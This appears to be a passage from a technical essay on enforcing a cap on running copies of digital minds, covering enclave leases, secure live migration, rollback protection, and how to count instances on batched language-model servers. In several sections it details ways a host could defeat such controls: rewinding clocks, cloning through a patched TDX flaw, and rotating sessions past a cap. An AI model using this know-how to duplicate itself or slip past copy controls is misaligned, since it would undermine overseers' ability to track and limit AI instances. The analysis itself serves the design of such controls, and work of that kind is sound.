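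A host can control the time that an enclave sees. Programs usually ask the operating system for the time, and the host runs the operating system. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways the operating system can mislead an enclave that reads the processor's cycle counter instead. It can interrupt the enclave, set the counter back and resume the enclave, or it can run the enclave in a virtual machine where the counter ticks more slowly. A TPM has a clock that the host cannot alter, but the operating system relays its answer and can delay it until the lease has expired. Soriente and colleagues (2018) relied on a time function in Intel's SGX software, but Trach and colleagues write that SGX lacks a trusted source of time. Fernandez and colleagues assume a sound clock and leave building one for later.

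Trach and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that the host can tamper with the counter only while it has interrupted the enclave. When an interrupt occurs, the processor saves the enclave's registers in a known part of the enclave's protected memory. The enclave writes a zero there in advance and later checks the value. If the value has changed, an interrupt has occurred, so the enclave stops relying on its lease and requests a new one. To test the counter's speed, the enclave times six calls to the processor's random number generator, which runs at a fixed rate regardless of the processor speed the host sets.

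The test is imprecise because the six calls took anywhere from 7,000 to 10,500 cycles, so a host can still change the speed somewhat without detection. Trach and colleagues therefore checked by computer what happens if an attacker can speed up or slow down clocks by up to 50%. The lease remained safe if the registry's lease was three times as long as the copy's. In the worst case, the copy's clock runs at half speed, so a ten-minute lease lasts 20 real minutes, while the registry's clock runs 50% fast and shows 30 minutes. A registry with an accurate clock would have to wait only 20 minutes, but in both cases slots stay empty for longer than the copy's lease.

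The repeated renewals would also make a mind depend heavily on its registry. An ordinary server interrupts its programs many times a second, and a copy that had to contact the registry after each interrupt could do little else. Some newer hardware offers a simpler solution. AMD's SEV-SNP has an optional feature, Secure TSC, that prevents the host from changing the speed or offset of the timestamp counter after a virtual machine has launched. A registry that relied on leases would need to require such a feature.

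### Expelling a healthy copy

A lease makes a copy stop if it loses contact, even if nothing is wrong with it. Dang and Chang acknowledge that AMES necessarily allows the "unjust excommunication" of a process that is working properly, because the group cannot reliably tell a slow machine from a crashed one. The expelled process eventually destroys its own enclave.

This rule is sensible for a program that checks passwords, because any other copy can answer the next request and the provider can start a replacement. If the copies are persons, a replacement does not make up for the loss. Suppose the eight silent copies of F began from the same file a year ago and have since lived in different places. Starting eight new copies would fill the slots, but it would not bring back the eight who stopped or what only they remembered.

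How much an expelled copy loses depends on what the loader saved before it stopped. If it saved everything, the copy is paused and can resume later with all its memories, having missed the time in between, like a patient under anaesthetic. If the last save was twelve hours before the loader stopped, the copy resumes without those twelve hours. If there is no saved state, or nobody can decrypt it, the copy is gone. Someone who thinks a person survives in any sufficiently similar copy may regard that as a small loss while 92 others are running, but that argument weakens the longer the copies have lived apart.

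In AMES, when an owner shuts a program down normally, each copy first saves its data under a key that the enclave can recover. Dang and Chang describe no such step for an expelled copy. The system that Fernandez and colleagues built could be worse for a digital mind, because it blocks a program without a valid lease from changing stored data. A mind that tried to save itself one second after its lease ended would fail and then stop.

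A loader for digital minds should therefore save before the lease ends. If a copy has received nothing from the registry by minute 8, it has two minutes left to save. At ten gigabits per second, writing a full terabyte takes longer than the whole lease. Writing only the changes since the last full save is much quicker, at under a second per gigabyte. This requires keeping a recent full save on the disk, encrypted under a key that the registry releases only together with a slot. The host could still delete the saved file, so it would be safer to also send backups elsewhere while the network is working.

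Saving the file does not guarantee that the mind will run again. In ReplicaTEE, a suspended copy does not count towards the limit and needs a free slot to resume. If eight of 100 copies are suspended and the registry gives their slots to new copies, the eight must wait until others stop, or the registry must pause eight others that have done nothing wrong. A pause with no set end can last indefinitely, which may be little better than deletion for the paused mind. The registry could reduce this risk by holding each slot open for a day before reassigning it, or by admitting new copies only up to 95 and reserving five slots for returning ones. Both methods leave capacity unused, and neither helps if an outage stops all 100 copies and some of their hosts never restart them.

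Uncounted copies are less of a problem for voting than for abuse, so a registry that only had to protect an election could let a silent copy run much longer before stopping it and accept a temporary excess. If the cap is meant to prevent mistreatment, it seems worth leaving a silent copy's slot empty until its lease expires. Under either policy, the registry's operator can stop any copy by declining to renew its lease.

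### When the file is no longer secret

The procedure works only because a copy needs something the registry holds. Soriente and colleagues note that a cloud provider can start as many enclaves as it likes if they require no secrets. ReplicaTEE's bound applies to programs that cannot work without a key, and AMES likewise treats a new process as non-functional until it receives one. Anyone who has F in readable form can run it outside the scheme and give it to others, while the registry still lists 100 copies.

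If the registry reissues leases too early and 108 copies end up running, the number returns to 100 when the old leases expire. After a leak, however, extra copies can keep running indefinitely. Changing the key does not help if the readable file has leaked, because that file can be used without the key. If only the key has leaked, re-encrypting F under a new one protects it only from people who never had the old encrypted file, and every host that ran F has that file on its disk.

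A higher cap also creates more places from which the file could leak, since each running copy needs a machine that holds the file in readable form in its protected memory. If, for illustration, each machine independently had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the file, the yearly risk with 100 machines would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

Companies can limit the damage from stolen software by releasing a better version, so that fewer people want the old one. A leaked file of a digital mind would lack whatever the licensed copies learned after the leak, but a copy started from it would still be a digital mind like the others.

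## Moving a mind between machines without leaving a duplicate

Cloud companies routinely move running virtual machines between servers to spread the load or to empty a server that needs repair. A digital mind would need to move for the same reasons, and also if its host went bankrupt or treated it badly. Under a cap on copies, the move must end with one running instance. Cloud operators, however, may normally clone a virtual machine or return it to an earlier snapshot, as Gu, Hua and colleagues (2017) point out in *Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud*.

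### Why the host cannot copy the memory

In an ordinary move, the host's software reads the virtual machine's memory, sends it to the new server and resumes the machine there. A trusted execution environment stops the host from reading that memory. The host can make an SGX chip write protected pages to disk, but the chip encrypts them with a key that never leaves it, so no other chip can load them. Sealed files are also tied to one chip, so a mind whose only saved state is sealed is lost if that chip fails.

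*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way around this, extracting the code, state and keys in readable form and loading them into the new machine. Under a cap on copies, that would give whoever carried out the move a readable copy of F.

A safer method uses the registry. The mind saves its state, encrypted with a key that the registry holds, then stops and gives up its slot. The registry then releases the key to a loader on the new machine. But the mind is switched off for the whole transfer, which takes about thirteen minutes for a terabyte at ten gigabits per second. Live migration shortens the interruption.

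### The steps of a live migration

Suppose a copy of F has to move from Oslo to Lyon. Designs differ in detail, but the steps are roughly these:

1. The Lyon host starts the approved loader, and the two loaders authenticate each other.
2. The Oslo loader creates a migration key, encrypts the mind's memory with it and sends the encrypted data while the mind keeps running.
3. The Oslo loader freezes the mind and sends whatever has changed in the meantime.
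4. The Oslo loader gives the migration key to the Lyon loader and makes itself unable to continue.
5. The Lyon loader decrypts the state and resumes the mind.

Repeating step 2 shortens the freeze. If the mind changes 125 megabytes of memory a second, a tenth of what the link carries, sending the full terabyte takes 800 seconds, and up to 100 gigabytes change in that time. Sending those takes 80 seconds and leaves 10 gigabytes, and another round leaves one. If the loader then freezes the mind, the last transfer takes 0.8 seconds. The method fails if memory changes faster than the link can carry it. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem for some cloud programs. An AI system with fixed weights would have less to send, because Lyon could load the weights from its own encrypted copy of F.

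In Gu and colleagues' design, the Oslo enclave checks the Lyon enclave's attestation report, just as the trust company would. The Lyon enclave identifies the Oslo enclave by a private key, which the owner gave the Oslo enclave after attesting it at start-up. The owner therefore takes no part in the move, which they consider necessary for practicality. A registry would want to take part, because otherwise its list would show the mind on the wrong chip.

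Freezing a program is hard because it needs the operating system to suspend its threads, and the host controls the operating system. In an example from Gu and colleagues, one thread moves 5,000 from account A to account B while another copies the enclave's memory. The operating system falsely reports that it has stopped the first thread. The copy then contains A's old balance of 5,000 and B's new balance of 5,000, which doubles the money. A mind copied this way might resume with only some of its memories updated. Their enclave therefore freezes itself by setting a flag. Every thread that sees the flag enters a loop that changes nothing, and copying begins only when all threads are in the loop or outside the enclave.

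### If the last message gets lost

Networks lose messages, and a dishonest host can block them, so no protocol can guarantee both that a copy survives the move and that only one does. The argument resembles the two generals problem, a result about agreement over an unreliable network.

Suppose a protocol uses n messages, and each machine must decide by some deadline whether to run the mind. If every message arrives, Lyon runs it and Oslo doesn't. If none arrives, Oslo has to keep running it, because Lyon never received the state. Now take the cases in between, where the first k messages arrive and the network loses all the rest. Going from k to k + 1 gives one machine one more message. The other machine sees exactly what it saw before, so it makes the same decision. At each step, then, only one of the two decisions can change, but the protocol has to get from

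(Oslo on, Lyon off) to (Oslo off, Lyon on)

and this requires changing both. At some value of k, either both machines run the mind or neither does. Adding confirmations only moves that point to a later message. Adding a registry does not remove it, because each message still reaches only one machine.

When a mind moves from a machine in Oslo to one in Lyon, the designer can choose whether a lost message risks leaving no instance running or two. If Oslo destroys its copy and then tells Lyon to start, losing that message leaves none. If Lyon starts first and then tells Oslo to stop, a lost message leaves both running. The first order is better for enforcing a cap on copies, but the mind being moved has reason to prefer the second.

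The deadline matters too. If Lyon can wait indefinitely for permission to start, the mind loses time but survives, as long as the message eventually arrives and nobody has lost the state.

### Which failure existing designs risk

Gu and colleagues' protocol could leave no running instance if a move fails, but it keeps the period of risk short. The Oslo enclave sends the migration key only after all the other data has arrived. If the network fails during the long transfer, the enclave can safely abandon the move by deleting the key, which makes the encrypted copy in Lyon useless. Once the Oslo enclave has sent the key, it refuses to resume. It also sets up a secure channel with only one target, even if several request one. In tests on laptops, moving a virtual machine with 64 small enclaves took 4.7% longer than moving one without enclaves, and the interruption grew by 3 milliseconds.

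Wilde and colleagues built Keyfort, a toolkit for RISC-V, an open processor design. Trusted firmware called the security monitor controls whether an enclave may run. To move an enclave from Oslo to Lyon, the Lyon monitor first creates the new enclave in a disabled state, so the host can't start it early. The Oslo enclave encrypts its state and stops accepting input, and the Lyon enclave restores that state. The Lyon monitor then has the Oslo monitor destroy the original, and the new enclave begins to accept input only after Oslo confirms the destruction.

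If something fails before that point, a timeout expires and Oslo resumes. If the confirmation gets lost, the original no longer exists and the new enclave never starts. The Oslo monitor can resend the confirmation a limited number of times, then alerts the owner. Wilde and colleagues considered keeping the original until Lyon reported success, which would have allowed automatic recovery, but decided against it because both enclaves might briefly run at once. Their target was software in cars, where an owner can investigate the alert. For a mind, a lost confirmation could mean losing everything since the last backup, because the protocol generally destroys the new enclave after a timeout.

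TALOS, a framework built by Vasileaidis and colleagues, terminates the original only after the mind has started on the new machine. A certified migration service on each machine keeps a register of the enclaves active there. When a machine in Lyon asks for a mind running in Oslo, the Oslo service checks its register, suspends the mind and sends its encrypted state. The Lyon service starts the mind, records the requests it makes to the operating system while reloading, and marks it as active in Lyon's register. It then sends Oslo a hash that covers this record. Oslo checks the hash, then terminates the original and marks it as moved.

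Oslo therefore destroys nothing until it has evidence that the mind restarted properly. But if the network loses that evidence, Lyon has a running instance while Oslo still holds a suspended one, and resuming that one would leave two running. Oslo also checks the mind's status when a request arrives but updates it only at the end, so the service would need another rule to refuse a second target whose request arrives in between.

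| Design | Last steps | If the final message gets lost | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Source sends the key and refuses to resume | No instance | 3 ms of extra interruption for 64 small enclaves |
| Keyfort | Source monitor destroys the original, then the target starts | No instance, and an alarm to the owner | Interruption under 0.7 s for states up to 16 KB, 3.7 s for 1 MB |
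| TALOS | Target starts, then the source ends the original | One running instance and one suspended | About 0.55 s for the whole move |

The TALOS figure is uncertain, because the average times Vasileaidis and colleagues list for its three phases add up to about 0.81 seconds. None of the three designs has moved anything close to the size of a mind. Keyfort's interruption grew by about three seconds per megabyte, and at that rate the interruption for a terabyte would last more than a month. The test board was small and had a slow processor, so a server should be much faster. A large mind would also keep most of its working data on GPUs, which these designs do not cover.

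Vasileaidis and colleagues also discuss eMotion, an SGX extension that lets the host's software move enclave pages over a trusted channel. They object that it needs new hardware and doesn't protect against cloning or rollback. They also consider Gu and colleagues' design vulnerable to cloning and forking, although Gu and colleagues meant to prevent forks by having the source refuse to resume.

### What the old machine still holds

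An attacker could exploit such a design with files that the enclave sealed before it left. Gu and colleagues' method keeps the Oslo enclave's threads in their loop forever, but it doesn't affect the Oslo disk. If the loader had sealed the key for F there, the host could still clone the mind from its last save. A loader that seals the key therefore has to make its files unusable before it leaves.

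A monotonic counter can keep the files left in Oslo from being used again. Suppose the last saved file contains the number 42 and the Oslo counter stands at 42. Before the mind leaves, the Oslo loader raises the counter to 43 without saving a new file, so the software will reject every file on the Oslo disk. If the Lyon counter stands at 7, the Lyon loader can record an offset of 35 and add it to every reading, so that 7 becomes 42. There is again a choice between loss and duplication. If Oslo raises its counter and the state then fails to reach Lyon, neither machine can continue, but if Oslo waits for Lyon's confirmation, both can. Vasileaidis and colleagues call transferring counters securely "non-trivial", and TALOS includes counter values in the state it moves.

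Keyfort adds counters in firmware, which would help on machines that lack them. Each counter belongs to a software identifier that stays the same when the software is updated. Using a counter added between 0.9% and 1.6% to the time it took to save or load a 16-byte state, and less than 0.01% for a one-megabyte state.

Keyfort's monitor also limits cloning directly by refusing to start more than N enclaves with the same measurement, with N = 1 by default, and it puts N in the attestation report. If a registry accepted only reports with N = 1, each chip identifier on its list would correspond to at most one enclave running that software, which neither SGX nor SEV-SNP can guarantee. The limit applies to each chip separately and counts programs rather than minds, so the registry would still have to add up the chips and check what each program runs. The limit also depends on storage that the host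 can't roll back. Otherwise, a host could restore old migration records after a crash, and the move might end with both enclaves running or neither.

### Live migration on Intel TDX

Intel's TDX can move a confidential virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain (TD), between servers. A small protected service on each server, the migration TD, handles the keys. *MigTD*, Intel's sample code for this service, checks both servers against a migration policy before it transfers anything. According to Intel's specification, the two services verify each other through attestation and agree on a transport key. The source service then generates a session key to encrypt the virtual machine's data and sends that key encrypted with the transport key. In AMD's SEV-SNP, a similar role belongs to a migration agent, a protected virtual machine identified in the guest's attestation reports.

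Much of the memory can move while the virtual machine runs. ksayid's *TDX Live Migration* explains that the source must stop before it can send its registers and other changing control data, and that a final start token ends this phase. If the move fails after the source issues this token, in Intel's design the source can resume only with an abort token from the target, which shows that the target will not run. TDX therefore risks leaving no running instance rather than two. Under a cap on copies, the registry should write the migration policy, because the policy determines which machines can receive the mind.

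Google and Intel examined the code of Intel TDX, including its support for live migration, in 2025 (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, 2026). They identified five vulnerabilities, all since patched, and 35 other weaknesses or suggested improvements (Neowin, *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*, 2026).

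One of the five would have defeated a cap. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation of CVE-2025-30513, a flaw in how the target imports a virtual machine's fixed settings. A host could change the settings after Intel's software checked them but before it used them, and so turn an ordinary virtual machine into one that allows debugging. The host could then read the entire decrypted state and build another virtual machine from it. The trust company's check of the debug flag at launch would not have helped, because the host could start a migration after the company had sent the key for F. Intel (2026) rated the flaw high severity and released firmware updates on 10 February.

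Intel also describes a four-month review with Microsoft's security researchers that covered live migration and examined 29 attack vectors. The two reviews and the patches are reassuring, but migration still adds complicated code at the point where protected state leaves the chip. For minds that can tolerate an interruption of several minutes, the registry could refuse virtual machines that permit live migration and instead move the minds by shutting them down and restarting them elsewhere.

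### Backups

A backup protects a mind against a fire in the data centre, but it is also a second copy that someone could start. A cap on running instances does not cover stored files, so preventing duplicates depends on controlling who can decrypt them.

Gu and colleagues built a version of their method for this purpose. The enclave encrypts the saved state with a key from its owner, and any enclave must pass attestation and get the key from the owner again before restoring the state. The owner can log every restoration and look for suspicious ones. Under a cap on copies, the registry would hold this key instead, since the owner might want an extra copy.

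As with any silent copy, the registry has to wait for the original's lease to expire before it releases the key. The restored mind would lack everything that happened after the backup, an average of twelve hours if backups are nightly.

A backup can also make a failed migration less serious. After freezing the mind, the Oslo loader could save the frozen state under the registry's key and destroy the original only once the registry confirms that it has a complete copy. If the last message to Lyon got lost, the registry could wait until any lease it had given Lyon expired, then restore the frozen state on a third machine. The mind would lose time but no memories, unless the registry lost the key or the file.

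### Returning to an older state with permission

A counter that rejects every old file stops a malicious host from rewinding a mind, but it also stops an honest host from repairing the mind by restoring an earlier state. Suppose a mind has saved states 1 to 5, and a faulty software update corrupted state 5. The counter is at 5, so the loader rejects state 3 even though everyone agrees that the mind should go back to it.

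*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes REBOUND, a system that lets cloud software return to an earlier state. To return to state 3, for example, a trusted program called the reference monitor creates a new state 6 with the same contents as state 3 and a pointer back to it, and the counter rises to 6. A host that simply supplies the old file for state 3 still fails, because the number in that file doesn't match the counter.

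The monitor keeps three lists: all versions, named snapshots, and an audit log of who did what and why. Each list is a hash tree to which the monitor can only add entries. After every change it computes

R = H(versions || snapshots || log)

from the top hashes of the three trees and seals R together with the counter. Nobody can then alter an old log entry without changing R.

Linking the lists to the counter prevents a subtler attack. Suppose a licensing authority has retired snapshot 2 because an intruder had tampered with the mind before it was taken. If the list of snapshots were sealed separately, a host could show an administrator an older, genuinely sealed list on which snapshot 2 was still approved, and the administrator would unknowingly restore the tampered mind. REBOUND checks every list against the latest R, which keeps a permanent record that snapshot 2 is retired, even if the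 host deletes the snapshot's data to save space.

A malicious host might crash the monitor while it prepares state 6 and try to use the unfinished result later. After any crash, the monitor therefore raises the counter by two, so anything prepared for number 6 becomes invalid and the next valid number is 7.

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases inside AMD confidential virtual machines. It added less than a second to returns that took about 20 seconds. After 100 releases of 25 items each, an operation took between half a second and one second per item. That would be fast enough for a mind that saved its state every hour. However, the tests did not involve the memory of running programs, and hashing a very large state would take extra time.

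REBOUND establishes which state is current but does not count the programs that have loaded it. A host could keep one instance running from state 5 in Oslo while another started from state 6 in Lyon. The registry would have to end the Oslo lease before approving the return, and record both events together.

REBOUND also can't prevent misuse by people with the authority to order a return. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised administrator could issue harmful commands but could not hide them, and suggest requiring approval from two out of three people for the most sensitive ones. An audit log may be enough for a software release, because the company can reinstall the newer version. If an administrator wrongly returned a mind to last month's state and then retired the later states, the log would show who did it, but the host might already have deleted the only copy of the mind's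 memories since that earlier state was saved.

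## Counting minds that share weights and batches

The procedures for limiting and moving copies treat one attested loader running F as one instance. That suits a mind with its own virtual machine, but companies run language models on servers that load the weights once and use them for dozens of conversations at the same time. If each of 64 conversations is an instance, a registry that lists one loader misses 63 of them.

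### One set of weights, many conversations

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the server runs a forward pass, which puts a list of numbers, called a vector, through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights. Stored keys and values link one pass to the next, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*. In each layer, the model computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information itself. When the model processes a later token, it compares a query with the stored keys and retrieves mainly the values whose keys match best. The server keeps a separate cache of keys and values for each conversation.

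Llama 3 70B is an open model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. Each token leaves eight keys and eight values in every layer, each a vector of 128 numbers, so one token adds 163,840 numbers to the key-value cache. At two bytes per number, that is about 328 kilobytes, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens has a cache of 3.3 gigabytes. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, but they don't change during a conversation, so every conversation on the server can use the same copy. If 64 conversations each had their own copy, the weights alone would need about nine terabytes. With one shared copy, the weights and all 64 caches need 350 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight Hopper GPUs.

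Sharing also saves time, because a GPU can multiply the weights by many vectors in one operation. In a toy example, the weights are a table with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), Anna's conversation has the vector (1, 2), and Ben's has (4, 0). The GPU puts the two vectors side by side and gets (4, 6) for Anna and (8, 0) for Ben. If Ben's vector changes to (5, 1), his result changes to (11, 3), but Anna's is still (4, 6). Conversations in a batch use the same weights and circuits but don't exchange information, except that a change in batch size can cause tiny rounding differences in their results.

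A large model also has to be split over several chips. The operator can give each of eight GPUs ten of the model's 80 layers and pass the vectors from one GPU to the next, or cut every table of weights into eight parts and combine the partial results in each layer. Either way, each GPU holds about 17.5 gigabytes of the weights and works on every conversation, but no GPU can produce a token alone.

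### How the batch changes

The simplest server starts a group of conversations together and waits until the longest reply is finished. Continuous batching avoids this wait by choosing the batch again before every step:

1. A new request joins a queue.
2. When there is enough free memory for its cache, the scheduler, the program that manages the queue, admits it.
3. The model processes the text that the conversation already contains and fills the cache.
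4. At each step, the GPUs compute one new token for every conversation in the batch and add its keys and values to that conversation's cache.
5. When a reply is finished, its place goes to the next request in the queue.

Suppose a server's batch has three places. Replies A, B and C need two, five and three tokens, and D, which needs two, is waiting. If the server waits for all three replies to finish, D starts at step 6 and finishes at step 7. With continuous batching, D takes A's place at step 3 and finishes at step 4 (ignoring the time needed to fill its cache). The batch then contains three conversations in steps 1 to 3, two in step 4 and one in step 5. A server that runs 30 steps a second could change its batch at every step, so a registry that contacts it once a minute cannot track the number of conversations from outside.

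### A cap of ten on one server

Suppose the Oslo server has eight GPUs, holds one model and serves 64 conversations at 30 tokens a second each. The hardware produces eight GPU reports, the loader records one file, and the scheduler lists 64 sessions. All three numbers are correct, but the server is under a cap of ten if the rule counts GPU reports or files, and over it if the rule counts sessions.

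| What the rule counts | Oslo's use of the cap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded copies of the file | 1 of 10 | Nine more such servers may start, for 640 conversations in all |
| Machines | 1 of 10, or 8 of 10 if each GPU counts | Nine more servers may start, or none if each GPU counts |
| Conversations | 64 of 10 | 54 conversations must stop |
| Computation, at 30 tokens a second per instance | 1,920 of 300 tokens a second | 54 must stop, or all 64 must slow to under five tokens a second |

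An operator could enlarge the batch from 64 to 100 conversations without changing a count of weight files or machines. The operator could also load the weight file twice, on two groups of four GPUs, and serve 32 conversations from each. The file count would then double, although the number of conversations stayed at 64.

A regulator that limits computation does not have to decide which calculations belong to which individual. Shiller considers using computation to estimate the scale of digital minds, but notes that someone still has to know what a given amount of it means. In the example, the regulator would have to justify the figure of 30 tokens a second. Unlike a limit on the number of instances, a limit on computation would also restrain very fast minds, since a single conversation running at 300 tokens a second would use the whole allowance.

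### Shared openings, drafts and pauses

Many conversations start with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. The keys and values for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so the server can compute and store them once for a shared opening. If 64 conversations share an opening of 4,000 tokens, storing its keys and values once takes 1.3 gigabytes instead of 84. Each conversation then adds its own keys and values from the point where its text differs.

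The server runs one computation with one cache while the texts share an opening, and 64 computations after they diverge. This seems to matter little if the opening is a page of instructions, but more if it is the record of a long conversation in which a digital mind formed memories and attachments. In that case, the approved software would be doing the live cloning that SGX prevents a host from doing. The operator could create 64 continuations without requesting another key from the registry, loading F again or starting another machine. Each continuation would initially take up only 328 kilobytes of memory per new token.

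A rule that counts conversations should therefore count a branch when the scheduler creates it, even if its text doesn't differ yet. Otherwise an operator could prepare 64 identical branches under a single entry and let them all diverge at once. The rule would also affect some ordinary services, which write several drafts of a reply and keep the best. A session with eight drafts takes eight places in the batch, so a cap of ten would allow only one such session at a time.

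Paused sessions create another gap. While a user reads a reply, the server may keep the cache or delete it and save only the transcript. It can rebuild the cache later by running the transcript through the same model, which Beckmann and Butlin call pre-filling. They report that the rebuilt cache is extremely similar to the original. The transcript of a 10,000-token conversation takes about 40 kilobytes, so a host that can read the weights could restart the mind from a file of that size. The registry would have to protect the transcript as carefully as any other saved state.

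If paused sessions don't count, an operator could rotate 64 conversations through ten slots. Each would run 16% of the time and produce almost five tokens a second. The batch would never hold more than ten, but all 64 would make progress every second. To prevent this, a session could keep its slot for an hour after its last token, which would limit the server to ten different conversations in any hour. But someone who comes back after lunch might find every slot taken.

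### What counts as one instance

Which of these counts is right depends on what an instance is, and philosophers who write about language models disagree about that. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, and that these entities have something like beliefs and desires. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he rejects the model itself as a candidate because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. He rejects hardware because successive turns of a conversation may run on machines in New York, Texas and California, each of which also serves many other conversations.

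This suggests that an instance is one model taking part in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. Some services switch between models within a conversation, so Chalmers instead identifies the individual with the thread, which continues when the model changes.

Beckmann and Butlin agree with him about hardware but not about the thread. In one of their examples, taken from research on Anthropic's language model Claude, the model had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the line, and the attention mechanism carried it forward until the line ended with that word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan. Processing the transcript would give it new internal states, and it might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin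 conclude that the conversation would contain two minds, one after the other.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects both views. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks the only links between forward passes are the transcript and the similarity of the weights, and that these are too little to sustain a lasting individual. He finds only single forward passes and physical implementations of the model plausible as candidates for consciousness. Beckmann and Butlin reply that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. This shows that the model carries over far more than text, but not that it has a subject to whom this matters.

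The count would change again if a mind is a stable character, or persona, that a model adopts, an idea Beckmann and Butlin take seriously. On one version, every conversation with the same character belongs to a single mind. They illustrate this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an uploaded engineer in parallel and erase his memory every day. It still seems natural to call all the copies the same man. The main objection is that such conversations share no memories, and the character could hold contradictory beliefs in different conversations. On another version, a complete change of character within a conversation ends one mind and starts a second.

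*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates a character's mind in the exchange between a user and one or more models, so an attested server would hold only part of what sustains it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like from within.

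Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what happens when a GPU cluster interweaves the computations of many chats, assuming that one chat running alone would be conscious. He finds two coherent answers, one that allows many minds in the cluster and one that allows at most one. He doesn't think it is clear how to choose between them.

| View of an instance | Instances on the Oslo server |
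|---|---|
| The model | 1 |
| The hardware running the model | 1 |
| A forward pass | 64 new ones at every step |
| One model in one conversation | 64 |
| The thread of a conversation | 64 |
| A character that the model adopts | 1, if all 64 conversations have the same character |
| Interwoven chats, on Shiller's two answers | Up to 64, or at most 1 |

### Identical minds

If the 64 sessions started with the same text, received the same messages and always chose the most probable next token, they would never diverge unless rounding differences changed a token. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same state. He defends Duplication, the view that there are two experiences, against Unification, the view that there is one experience with two physical bases. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two.

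Bostrom's main argument against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. If the universe is also infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could cause any new pain. Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Measurements of the temperature of space support a value of 2.7 kelvin because far more observers would get that reading if it were true. Under Unification, each possible experience exists only once, however many observers have it, so the number of observers could not provide that support.

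The philosopher Arnold Zuboff had defended Unification, and Bostrom cites his as the only explicit opinion he could find. In a 2008 mailing-list exchange, a contributor named Bruno called Bostrom's ethical argument "wishful thinking" and suggested that ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. Bostrom's argument does infer what exists partly from what would be morally tolerable, which will not persuade everyone.

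Bostrom asks when one mind becomes two by imagining a conscious computer made of copper wires. Drawing an imaginary line lengthwise down the middle of each wire changes nothing, but insulating the wires along that line creates two computers, because each half could now compute something different if it received a different input. Moving the halves apart afterwards doesn't change the number of computers.

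The Oslo server fits neither stage exactly. If it processes 64 identical sessions as separate columns in a batch, each column would respond independently to a different message, so Bostrom's test suggests 64 experiences. But all the columns use the same weights and chips, unlike his insulated halves. If the server instead detects that the sessions are identical, computes each token once and sends it to 64 users, there is only one computation. A programmer who added this feature to save electricity might reduce the number of experiences from 64 to one without any user noticing. Under Duplication, a spare machine that repeated every step of a mind's computation in case the original failed would add a second experience, even if the spare never sent anyone a message.

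Bostrom also thinks the number of minds need not be whole. If a computer's components follow the program only with some probability but happen to make no errors, he finds it arbitrary to draw a sharp line between running the program and not running it. He suggests such a machine might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. He considered fractional minds a theoretical matter at the time, but a cap of N instances would provide no way to count them.

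### Which facts hardware can supply

Digital minds would be easier to count if each ran on its own chip, because the number of machines would match the number of minds. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls a mind "enbrained" to the degree that particular physical parts perform its main functions consistently and serve no other mind. Human minds largely meet this condition, but current leading AI systems do not. A random-number service also falls short because its hardware, though specialized for one function, serves many customers at once. Shiller expects that robots might move toward dedicated chips because they need fast local responses, but sees little reason for large shared servers to do so.

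Minds that learn by changing their weights would also be easier to count than today's language models. Once 64 copies had learned different things, they could no longer share exactly the same weights. The server would need either 64 full weight files or one shared file and 64 sets of changes, and the loader could record each one.

Attested hardware and the software it measures could establish how many GPUs the shared server is using, which file the loader opened, how many sessions and branches are active, and how many tokens they produce. No further measurement would settle whether the server is running 64 minds, one or none, because people who agree on all those facts can still disagree about what makes a mind. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels at which to count language models. Beckmann and Butlin interpret them as saying that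 the right level can vary with context.

That seems sensible for a cap. Counting branches protects better against mistreatment, because an undercount would leave possible minds unprotected. For votes and stipends, a society could instead give one share to everything that descends from the same file, however many conversations that includes. The registry could record files, sessions, branches and tokens separately, so legislators could change the rule later without replacing the hardware.

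### Attesting the size of a batch

Neither the launch measurement nor a GPU's report shows how many conversations a server handles, so the limit would have to be part of the measured software that sends work to the GPUs. The procedure could be:

1. The registry checks the server's attestation report and grants it a lease for a number of slots, say six in Oslo, leaving four for Lyon.
2. The scheduler assigns a slot to each conversation and each branch, and makes the rest wait.
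3. Before every step, a small checking program confirms that each cache in the batch belongs to a conversation with a slot.
4. The software lists the highest number of conversations and the tokens produced since the last report, and includes a hash of the list in a new attestation report.
5. The registry compares the list with the lease and decides whether to renew it.

The check in step 3 prevents an excess, while the list in step 4 only reveals one afterwards. The checking program must count caches rather than columns of numbers, because a newly admitted conversation may fill thousands of columns while the model processes its opening. Like the loader, this program should be small and separate from the serving software, which is complicated and changes often.

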